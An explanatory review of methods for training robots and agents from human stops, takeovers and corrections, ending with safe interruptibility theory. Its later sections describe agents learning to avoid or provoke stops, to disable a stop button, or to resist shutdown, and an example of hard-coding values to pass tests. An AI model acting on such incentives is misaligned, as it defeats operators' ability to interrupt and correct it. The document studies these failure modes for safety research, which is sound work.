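The stops don't select a single policy, so in RLIF the policy also depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices. The algorithm rewards a small amount of randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight on entropy approaches zero, RLIF amounts to ordinary entropy-seeking training where every stop-free action earns zero reward. The agent therefore avoids stops and otherwise behaves as randomly as it can.

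Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, which the agent already had, typically from imitating demonstrations. RIFT gives the agent a reward of −1 for each stop and subtracts a penalty for departing from the prior policy.

A one-step example shows the difference. Suppose the arm's prior policy delivers the cup cleanly with probability 0.3, swings it over the tiles with probability 0.6 and stands still with probability 0.1. The operator stops only the swing over the tiles. If ω is the weight on entropy or on staying close to the prior, the two methods choose each action a with a probability proportional to

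RLIF: exp(−φ(a) / ω)

RIFT: prior(a) × exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Here φ is 1 for the swing over the tiles and 0 for the other two actions. With ω at 0.2, the exponential for the swing is about 0.007, so both methods give the swing almost no probability. That probability approaches zero as ω does. RLIF then divides the probability equally between the other two actions, while RIFT keeps their original three-to-one ratio.

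| Action | Prior policy | Avoiding stops with entropy | Avoiding stops near the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the cup | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Swings over the tiles | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Neither agent is stopped any more, and both deliver more cups than before training. But the first now stands still half the time, five times as often as before. If a delivery is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, the two actions that avoid a stop differ in value by 1, which is as uninformative as stops can be in this example. If the operator also intervened whenever the arm stood still, the difference would be 0, and an agent trained by either method would deliver the cup every time.

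RIFT does better here entirely because of the prior policy. If the prior had delivered the cup with probability 0.1 and stood still with probability 0.3, the policy trained with RIFT would deliver the cup only a quarter of the time, while the one trained with RLIF would still deliver it half the time. If the operator had instead wanted the arm to stand still because the cup was dirty, the stops and both trained policies would have been the same. RIFT's tendency to deliver the cup therefore rests on an assumption made by whoever trained the prior, and the stops neither support nor contradict that assumption.

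Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever the face contains at least two distinct points, any rule for picking one of them will pick wrongly for some true reward function. They also trained a policy from scratch on only the stops, to serve as a prior that should be no help. This policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it.

Because RIFT stays near the prior, it can't raise the rate of stops above the prior's, however poor the prior is, and it lowers the rate unless the prior's is already as low as possible. RLIF has no such guarantee if the weight on entropy is too large. Suppose the prior swings over the tiles only 10 per cent of the time and ω is 2. RLIF would then swing over them about 23 per cent of the time, because its reward for randomness outweighs its penalty for stops, while RIFT would do so about 6 per cent of the time.

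### The lander that stays in the air

In the lander experiment described earlier, RLIF kept the craft away from the ground, while RIFT landed it. RLIF's policies also varied a great deal between training runs, as one would expect if every way of staying in the air scores the same.

Pronovost and colleagues then tightened the rule on descent speed so that it would also have stopped the expert's landings. RIFT corrected the fault in a way nobody had demonstrated, by approaching more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy and sometimes circling back to try again after failing to land. It did less well and sometimes crashed under rules based on horizontal movement, which don't account for hitting the ground.

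They also used a more general supervisor, which intervened anywhere the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. With a low threshold, the stops were highly informative and RLIF did well. As the threshold rose, RLIF got worse, while RIFT kept improving on its prior policy. Results were similar for a simulated running robot, where RLIF learned to bounce up and down while creeping forward. The gap between the two methods was largest when the stops were uninformative and the prior was good.

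Real supervisors react late and make mistakes, so Pronovost and colleagues also tested delayed, mistaken and missed stops. These are the average success rates:

| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stop comes 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stop comes 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 90% chance of a mistaken stop during a good run | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 99% chance of a mistaken stop during a good run | 0.59 | 0.61 |
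| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Missed stops do little harm to RIFT's performance because they weaken the penalty without changing where it falls. Mistaken stops do more harm because each one ends the run, so the agent never sees what would have come next. At a 99 per cent chance of a mistaken stop, the two methods are indistinguishable.

All of these supervisors were programs, and defenders of RLIF could reply that a person would not let a lander hover forever. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow stalled progress, and Wu and colleagues likewise expect people to step in when an agent gets stuck. Such interventions would remove hovering from the minimal-intervention face. The reply is persuasive for takeovers, because a person who takes the controls can get the craft moving again. It is weaker for emergency stops, because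 people have little reason to stop a machine that is already doing nothing. Pronovost and colleagues did no experiments with human supervisors, so it remains unclear how informative people's stops are in practice.

### A penalty that nobody wrote

An agent can learn to avoid stops even if its engineers never penalise them. An emergency stop ends the run, so engineers may tell the learner that nothing follows it. The learner then values the situation after the stop at zero and loses whatever reward it expected to collect from there. Suppose the next situation is worth 5 points, the discount factor is 0.99 and the engineers set a penalty of 1 point for the stop. If the learner treats the stop as the end of everything, the action that led to it is worth −1. If it treats the stop as a break in the recording, the action is worth −1 + 0.99 × 5, or 3.95. Ignoring the future reward therefore lowers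 the action's value by 4.95 points, almost five times the penalty that the engineers chose.

Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training the lander with no penalty for stops. The policy should have stayed the same, but it shifted to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore recommend the second treatment, in which the run ends but the learner still counts the estimated value of the situation that would have come next.

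Ending the run can also teach the agent to seek stops if it expects to lose points by continuing. Under the reward function described earlier, the arm loses one point per second and gains 10 when the cup reaches the shelf. If the arm is still 12 seconds away, continuing is worth −2 and ending the run is worth 0, so the arm has a reason to get itself stopped. Whether an agent learns to seek or avoid stops can therefore depend on how points are counted, which has nothing to do with why the operator pressed the button.

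### The car that stayed parked

Huang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when the supervisor was human. They trained a car in a driving simulator without a task reward. An experienced driver watched with hands on a steering wheel and took over when the car seemed about to get into danger. The car learned from the driver's actions during takeovers and received a penalty at the first step of each one.

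When the cost was a constant 1, the car learned to stay where the simulator had placed it. It reached its destination in 2 per cent of test runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that badly timed takeovers may have disrupted its learning. A simpler explanation is that a parked car is in no danger, so a driver who watches for danger has no reason to take over. Standing still was one way to avoid the cost, as hovering was for the lander.

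Without the penalty, the car tended to drive straight at the edge of the road, and again succeeded in only 2 per cent of test runs. The driver always rescued it and drove well afterwards. The learning algorithm credited that good driving to the situations that had led to the takeover, so the car in effect learned to seek takeovers.

What worked was a cost that depended on how much the car and the driver disagreed:

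cost = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the driver's action)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for the pedals. If the car accelerates straight ahead and the driver brakes without steering, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the driver keeps accelerating but steers slightly to one side, the cost is about 0.05. With this cost, the car reached its destination in 85 per cent of test runs. The formula ignores the size of an action, so the cost is zero when a driver takes over only to press the accelerator more gently, even if the car's speed was the whole problem.

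Huang and colleagues ran each of the two failed versions only once, with a single driver, so the exact figures should not be given much weight. However, the gap between 2 and 85 per cent is large, and they report that Li and colleagues had earlier seen the same behaviour in a similar system. The remedy also loses some of the penalty's appeal, because it needs a record of what the person did after taking over. An emergency stop provides no human action to compare with the agent's, so every stop would have to carry the same penalty.

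## Learning from what the person does after taking over

The parked car in Huang and colleagues' experiment learned to drive only once the penalty depended on what the human driver did next. That result fits the view that a stop mainly shows where to look for a preference, and the correction shows what it is. When the operator grabs the arm above the tiles and brings the cup back over the counter, the grab shows only that something was wrong, while the movement that follows shows one way to fix it. The correction also produces much more data than a button press. If the arm receives ten commands a second, a five-second correction records 50 human actions.

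### Copying the correction

The simplest way to use those actions is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce what a person did in each recorded situation. Its errors compound, because a small mistake takes the agent somewhere the person never went, where it is likely to make a bigger one. If the operator always kept the cup above the counter, the demonstrations don't show how to bring it back once it is over the tiles.

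An earlier method, DAgger, lets the half-trained policy wander into such situations and collects an expert's actions there. At each step, a weighted coin toss decides whether the expert's action or the policy's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, objected that this suits human experts badly. To a driver whose steering works only some of the time, the car seems to lag, and the driver may change how they steer, which spoils the data. Their version, in which HG stands for "human-gated", goes as follows:

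1. Train a first policy on human demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation.
3. The person takes over, brings the car back to safety with full control, and then hands it back.
4. Add the situations and human actions from that recovery to the training data.
5. Train a new policy on all the data and return to step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the real-car tests produced too little data for these differences to mean much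 statistically.

They also found some support for the idea that takeovers help identify situations the policy handles badly. Their policy was a group of neural networks, and they measured its doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. Simulated cars that started in situations where doubt was above the threshold collided about 12 times as often as those that started below it.

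HG-DAgger learns only from what the person does after taking over. It keeps no data from when the policy was driving, so it has no record that the person objected to a particular action. It also copies the person's faults, and an arm that copied the operator's nine-second rescue of the cup would be no faster than the operator.

### Corrections as experience

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) kept the takeovers but replaced the copying with reinforcement learning. Their system, HIL-SERL, rewards the robot when an image classifier judges that the task is complete, and gives almost no reward otherwise. It stores demonstrations and training experience separately. The robot's own actions go only into the training store, while the operator's corrections go into both. Each round of learning draws equally from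 the two stores, so corrections make up a larger share of the data used for learning than of the running time.

If the operator's way of finishing the job is slow, the robot can find a faster one by trial and error, because discounting makes faster solutions more valuable. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test run on tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average, using HG-DAgger with a similar amount of human help for most tasks. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation.

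Corrections mattered a great deal on some tasks. When Luo, Xu and colleagues removed them and supplied about ten times as many demonstrations instead, the success rate fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard. It stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard to correct partway through.

These results show that corrections help a robot learn. They are weaker evidence that corrections reveal what people want, because in HIL-SERL the classifier defines success. If the classifier checks only whether the cup is on the shelf, the arm could use the operator's corrections to learn how to reach the shelf, then later go back to crossing the tiles because that route is faster.

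In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) define the robot's goal through the person's corrections, without a task reward. At each step of a takeover, their method trains the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the robot's proposed action towards −1, then uses reinforcement learning to spread these values to other situations. It also trains the robot to copy the person. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned their task, avoiding obstacles or following a person, within 15 minutes. With this method, an arm could learn to stay off the tiles even if crossing them got the cup to the shelf sooner. A limitation, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method assumes the person's actions are optimal.

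HIL-SERL has done less well in later comparisons. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods the same 20 demonstrations and a short period of training on five tasks with a real robot arm. HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five. It succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time at pushing a T-shaped block into place, compared with 16.7 per cent for HIL-SERL, and 5 per cent of the time at picking up and inserting a plug, compared with 0 per cent. In *UniIntervene++*'s tests, HIL-SERL averaged 83.67 per cent success, but with a human intervention rate of 54 per cent. Copying the person seems to help early in training, when the robot rarely earns any reward, but to limit the robot once it could do better than the person.

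### Takeovers in current robot models

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), engineers still adapt these models mainly by training them to imitate demonstrations on the target robot, but reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale. The survey's example is RECAP, a method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues developed at the company Physical Intelligence and described in *π∗0.6* (2025).

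RECAP trains a robot on demonstrations, its own runs and expert takeovers. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, which gives an estimate of whether each action was better or worse than expected. The robot's policy then trains on all the data, with a label that marks the better actions. When the robot is working, it is given the "better" label so that it produces the kind of action that had that label in training. One robot trained with RECAP made espresso drinks for 13 hours. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

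The retail-robot project in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this method and gives every human correction a positive label, whatever the network estimates. This prevents the network from mislabeling useful corrections, but it also gives clumsy corrections a positive label even when the network correctly rates them low.

TIDE, the system in *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), labels each stretch of 50 actions by whether the person or the policy produced it, without estimating quality. It leaves out stretches that mix the two. The policy trains on both kinds and then always runs with the label set to "human". On four two-armed tasks, including folding a towel and packing a chain into a box, each training session took less than an hour. The robots did better than robots trained on an equal amount of extra demonstrations. They did about as well as robots that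 waited until all the data had been collected before training on takeovers, so the main benefit of learning during the session was speed.

It is harder to tell how much recent progress comes from corrections. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports that a fleet of 16 two-armed robots averaged 95 per cent success on eight tasks, but the robots learned from their own runs as well as from human interventions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes training across 96 robots using only the outcomes of runs, with no corrective actions.

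### A bonus for corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose a compromise between copying a correction and treating it as ordinary experience. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward whenever the person is in control. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the person did, and the task reward measures how well it works. As takeovers become rarer, a smaller share of the data includes the bonus, so it has less influence.

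The difficulty is that reinforcement learning passes value backwards, from later steps to earlier ones. Suppose that putting the cup on the shelf gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the arm keeps to the counter at the first step, the second step is certain to put the cup on the shelf, so keeping to the counter is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The arm can instead swing out over the tiles, where the operator takes over and tries to put the cup on the shelf. This works only 80 per cent of the time because the angle is awkward, so the correction is worth 0.8. If the arm can learn to make the same correction, swinging out is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and keeping to the counter is the better choice.

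Adding a bonus of 0.5 for the correction raises its value to 1.3. A learner with a single value estimate passes this back to the first step and values swinging out at 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. That is more than the 0.9 for the counter, so the arm learns to swing out over the tiles in order to make the correction.

Q-OIL prevents this with two estimates:

T(s, a) = reward + γ T(s′, a′)

O(s, a) = reward + bonus + γ T(s′, a′)

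Here s and a are the current situation and action, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. T counts only the task reward. O adds the bonus for the current step but uses T for the value of all later steps. The policy learns to choose actions with high O.

| Action | Task reward only | One estimate with bonus | Q-OIL's O |
|---|---|---|---|
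| Step 1: keep to the counter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Step 1: swing over the tiles | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Step 2: make the correction | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The correction is still worth making when the arm is already above the tiles, but moving the arm there no longer is. A bonus of 0.5 is close to what the robot can collect over a whole takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues normally used a bonus of 0.025 at every step, and with their discount factor of 0.99, a takeover lasting 20 steps adds about 0.46.

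In simulations with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, success hardly changed with two estimates but fell with one estimate as the bonus grew. In a simple grid navigation task, the bonus spread through a single estimate to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck.

The second estimate keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier actions, but a successful rescue can still make the mistake before it look good, as it did for Huang and colleagues' car when takeovers carried no penalty. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators against repeatedly using long takeovers to finish the task, because this inflates the robot's estimates and can make training unstable. To address the problem, ReF-HIL takes up to ten of the robot's actions just before each takeover and pushes their values below that of an action learned from successful human runs. This in effect penalises the behaviour that led to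 the stop, while the robot also learns from the correction.

Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods on three simulated tasks with a simulated supervisor. It also did best when four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, while HIL-SERL and RLIF, the method that penalises stops, failed to learn in the time available. On a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg, its success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised all the real-arm training.

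The most informative comparison involves two-armed robots running a pretrained vision-language-action model. Teegavarapu and colleagues left the model fixed and trained a small policy to adjust its movements. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) contrasts this approach with retraining the whole policy. The researchers compared Q-OIL with a method that combines the task reward with copying the person's corrections, which is the same as Q-OIL with a bonus of zero, so the comparison isolates the effect of the bonus.

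| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Human control without bonus | Human control with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The human-control columns show the share of training steps during which the person had control. The pouring result comes from only ten test runs per method, so the size of that gain is uncertain, but both tasks show a gain.

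### Poor corrections and different plans

A bad correction is misleading evidence of what the person wants. In a study of human participants, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections were often inefficient and could follow a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. They then designed Q-OIL and tested it with simulated corrections of varying quality. HG-DAgger was competitive when the supervisor always succeeded. Every method did worse as the supervisor got worse, but Q-OIL remained ahead, and its lead was largest with the weakest supervisors.

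ReF-HIL handles poor corrections by using human actions to define a region in which the robot may search for better ones. Training pulls the robot back towards a learned human action if it leaves the region, but doesn't penalise it for departing from what people did within the region. When Luo, Wang and colleagues added a constant pressure to imitate inside the region, success at routing two cables after about 70 minutes was 45 per cent instead of 90, though they trained each version only once. Even the region can be too strict, as removing it on a gear-assembly task raised success from 95 to 100 per cent.

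A good correction can also mislead. Suppose the arm is about to grip the cup from the left and hesitates, so the operator takes over and grips it from the right, though either grip would work. A policy that imitates both people's actions and its own may switch between the two grips or aim somewhere in the middle. Peng and colleagues' method would mark the left-hand grip as bad, although the operator objected only to the delay. Q-OIL favors the right-hand grip for a while but lets the robot return to the left if that brings more reward.

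This is a problem for the view itself as well as for the algorithms. Every correction includes details that the person cares about, such as keeping the cup off the tiles, and details that they don't, such as which side to grip, and one correction isn't enough to tell them apart. MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, has some further evidence because it also learns from what the operator watched without stepping in, including any left-hand grips.

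### Replies to software agents

Programmers who interrupt a software agent usually correct it in text. The reply "that's wrong" only signals a mistake, as an emergency stop does, while "you should have checked the file first" also describes a better action. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system for agents built around this difference.

After each of the agent's turns, a second language model reads the user's next message or the output of the tool the agent ran. It rates the turn as good, bad or neither several times, and the majority rating becomes a score of +1, −1 or 0. If the message also contains a usable correction, the second model condenses it into a short hint. The system then adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the agent would have been to choose each word. Training moves the agent towards those probabilities when it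 doesn't have the hint.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three users, all played by a language model. A student wanted homework without obvious signs of AI, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions until the agent met a user's wishes in its first response three times in a row. When one agent served all three users, this took an average of 10.3 sessions with scores and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone.

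Hints did worst on their own. Each contains more information than a score, but the agent gets a score after nearly every turn and a hint only when the user explains what to do. Hints can also do harm. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random took 16.1 sessions, slightly worse than the 15.8 for scores alone, while choosing those that stayed close to the agent's existing behaviour took about 12.5. The wishes in these tests were simple enough for a program to check, such as a minimum length, so real users' preferences could be much harder to learn.

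Programmers often correct an agent by rewriting its code without explaining why. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used these rewrites to train a code-completion model at Tencent. When the model makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats whatever code is now between the two as the right answer. A language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, further checks remove faulty code and passwords, and the completion model is trained to produce the result. Like HG-DAgger, this training uses only the correction, not the rejected suggestion.

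Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among outside users, it was 37.55 per cent with Echo and 25.01 per cent without. A model could raise its acceptance rate just by withholding suggestions when unsure, and Echo includes examples in which the right response is to suggest nothing. Dong and colleagues found that too many of these examples made the model suggest too little. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose inside the company, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent, so withholding more suggestions cannot explain the whole improvement.

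Echo assumes that programmers leave behind the code they want. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code may instead be a quick fix. A programmer who hard-codes a value to make a test pass has corrected the agent, but would probably not want it to do the same next time.

### When there is no correction

After an emergency stop, most of these methods have little or nothing to learn from. HG-DAgger records only human actions, so it records nothing. Q-OIL has no corrective action to reward. TIDE discards the whole run if someone stops it before the task is complete, including any part that went well. Peng and colleagues' method could still give −1 to the interrupted action, but that would be just another penalty for being stopped. OpenClaw-RL can learn from an annoyed reply, but not from a user who cancels the run without replying.

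ReF-HIL comes closest to a solution. Its operators can mark a situation as unrecoverable, and the learner then values that situation as one from which it will never succeed. This works because the mark has an agreed meaning, whereas operators may press a stop button for reasons unrelated to the task.

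## Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

An operator may press stop for reasons unrelated to how well the agent is working, such as the end of a shift or rain. Under most of the methods described so far, the agent would still learn something from that stop. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) argues instead that an operator's override should not affect the policy the agent ends up with. The paper assumes that the designer has already written a correct reward function. If so, the agent doesn't need stops to learn what people want, and anything it learns from them is a distortion. In the worst case, an agent that loses reward at every stop learns to disable the button.

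In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6. It can also go outside, which earns nothing, and then carry a box in, which earns 1 because the owner cares more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns 0. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from its own results settles on sorting. It avoids being stopped but neglects the work the owner cares about more, even though the person stopped it only to keep it dry.

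### Acting as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong treat an override as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in the world. During an interruption, the agent follows a substitute rule, the interruption policy, such as "go back inside" or "stop moving". To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the agent had chosen those actions itself. In situation s, the agent takes action a with probability

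θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is the probability that an interruption is signaled in situation s, which is 1 if, for example, s includes a pressed button. θ is the probability that the agent obeys the signal. It is a setting in the agent's design and doesn't depend on how often people press the button. Orseau and Armstrong let θ change over time, so it is a schedule rather than a fixed value.

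An agent's own policy is safely interruptible if its choices can still become as good in the long run as those of the best policy for a world without interruptions. For every rule for when to interrupt and every interruption policy, there must be some schedule, with θ rising to 1, that makes this happen. In the strong version, the shortfall shrinks to zero, and in the weak version, its average over time does. MIRI, a research institute associated with Armstrong, put the aim more simply, saying that the agent should act as though no further interruption will ever come. It then has no reason to prevent or provoke interruptions.

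The word "interruptible" has since taken on other meanings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) measures how accurately language models answer when someone cuts their reasoning short or changes the problem partway through. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web-browsing agents adapt when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request. The warehouse robot could be interruptible in all three senses and still learn from its interruptions to stay indoors.

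### Two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms for estimating Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

Q-learning: target = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′

Sarsa: target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent executes next

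Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves. These targets make Q-learning off-policy and Sarsa on-policy.

Suppose the robot has already learned that, once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back empty-handed is worth 0. It cannot sense the rain. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and let each estimate be the average of its targets so far. The table shows the estimated value of going outside over four trips, with rain on the second and fourth.

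| Trip | Action executed outside | Sarsa's target | Sarsa's estimate | Q-learning's target | Q-learning's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries a box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Goes back, on the operator's override | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Carries a box | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Goes back, on the operator's override | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Sarsa's estimate settles at 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot stays in. Q-learning's estimate stays at 1, so the robot goes out. On the rainy trips, Q-learning learns that going back empty-handed earns nothing, which is equally true on dry days. It doesn't learn that somebody will make the robot go back.

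With Sarsa, a more reliable button makes the problem worse. If the robot obeys a share θ of the recalls, it learns a value of 1 − θ/2 for going outside. When it ignores half of them, that value is 0.75 and it keeps fetching boxes. Once it obeys more than 80 per cent, the value falls below 0.6 and it stays inside.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a variant, Safe-Sarsa, that makes one change: it draws the a′ in its target from the agent's own policy, even when an override determines what the agent does next. On a rainy trip, the robot would have carried the box under its own policy, so the target is 1 (or slightly less while the robot still explores).

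### Why the agent has to ignore some presses

The example worked because the robot learned on dry days what carrying a box was worth. With a rain sensor, it would treat "outside in the rain" and "outside in the dry" as separate situations. If the operator always recalls the robot in the rain and the robot always obeys, it never carries a box in the rain, so its estimate for doing so stays at its initial value, say 0. Q-learning's target for going outside is then 0 on rainy trips and 1 on dry ones, so Q-learning also values going outside at 0.5, and the robot stays in. To learn what carrying a box in the rain is worth, the robot sometimes has to do it while the operator is calling it back.

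This is why θ must start below 1 and rise slowly. Orseau and Armstrong prove that either of these schedules is slow enough, provided that the agent's rate of random exploration falls at a matching pace:

θ = 1 − c / √n(s)

θ = 1 − c / log t

Here n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited situation s, t is the number of steps so far, and c is any constant above 0 and up to 1. With c at 1, the first schedule reaches 90 per cent obedience after 100 visits to a situation and 99 per cent after 10,000. The second reaches 90 per cent after about 22,000 steps but takes about 485 million to reach 95 per cent. A smaller c raises obedience, and with c at 0.01 the first schedule starts at 99 per cent. But the agent then tries the forbidden actions so rarely that it learns their value much more slowly.

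The drawback is that the agent ignores some presses in exactly the situations that make people press. That may be tolerable for a robot that gets wet, but not for an arm swinging towards someone's face. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) also object that engineers would have to find a workable schedule by experiment. The proven rates guard against an extreme case, an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) expect that faster rates would work in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster θ could rise without losing the guarantee.

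### What the theorems cover

Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense under certain conditions, while ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The task must have finitely many situations and actions, and bounded rewards. The learning rates must shrink, but not so fast that learning stalls. The agent must explore less over time but still try every action in every situation infinitely often.

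The most restrictive condition is that the agent must be able to get from any situation to any other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover tasks where an accident can't be undone, such as a cup breaking or a robot falling off a cliff, even though people press stop buttons largely to prevent such accidents.

Orseau and Armstrong drop this condition for an idealised agent that no computer could run. The agent has a list of every deterministic world that a program could simulate. It follows the best policy for the first world on the list that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random for a while. They prove that this agent is weakly safely interruptible if θ rises as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). To reach even that rate, they had to make the agent explore more often than the original design, which would have let θ rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t).

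They offer the result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to avoid losing reward. In *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, Armstrong (2016) adds that finding a method to fit any particular kind of agent is generally not too hard.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, replies that the approach only changes what an agent learns after somebody has interrupted it. It does not cover an agent that pursues a future outcome, realizes it must keep running to achieve it, and foresees that someone might press the button before anyone has. Such an agent would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

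The reply seems right about agents that can reason about their own hardware. In every world the idealised agent considers, actions lead to observations and an override changes only the actions, so the button's effect is missing. A coding agent, however, could learn about its own cancel command by reading the documentation. Later work on training agents to be neutral about shutdown, and shutdown tests on language models, are more directly relevant to that case.

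### How the data can break the guarantee

Q-learning keeps the robot going outside only if the override is recorded correctly in the data. If a stop ends the run instead of replacing an action, and the learner counts no value after the stop, the target on a rainy trip is 0 for both algorithms, and both value going outside at 0.5. If the learner instead counts the estimated value of the next situation, as Pronovost and colleagues recommend, Q-learning's target returns to 1.

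The guarantee also fails if the log records the action the robot intended instead of the one it executed. On a rainy trip, the log then shows that the robot carried a box and earned nothing. The estimated value of carrying a box, and so of the best action outside, falls to 0.5, and even Q-learning learns to keep the robot indoors to avoid people's interruptions.

| How the override enters the data | Sarsa's value for going outside | Q-learning's value for going outside |
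|---|---|---|
| Replaces the action, and the log records the executed action | 0.5 | 1 |
| Replaces the action, and the log records the intended action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ends the run, and the learner counts nothing afterwards | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting every run that contains an interruption would work in the warehouse, since only the dry trips would remain, but *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where it fails. The agent has two actions, worth 1/2 and 1/3 on average if we ignore discounting. Whenever the second action leads to a particular bad situation, someone interrupts the agent, and the learner deletes the run. In the surviving runs, the second action averages 2/3, so the agent learns to prefer it, does worse, and is interrupted more often.

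Riedl and Harrison consider other quick fixes. Switching off learning during an interruption does not help if it amounts to ending the run. Compensating the agent for lost reward requires giving the right amount in the right situations, and a wrong amount can leave the agent with an incentive to disable the button. That incentive can be large. In their grid world, a trained agent earned 9,967 points per trial without interruptions and 5,655 when a simulated operator began pressing the button.

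One proposal is to switch the agent's sensors and controls to a virtual copy of its surroundings when the operator presses the button. The agent goes on working and collecting reward in this simulation while the operator moves the real machine. The agent could still lose reward while the machine returns to its work, so a frozen copy of the policy first steers the machine back to a place that yields the highest reward seen so far. The learning agent leaves the simulation only after that. The simulation has to match reality closely, because the agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder there, or to seek it if the task is easier. But with a good enough simulation, the agent would not have to ignore any presses.

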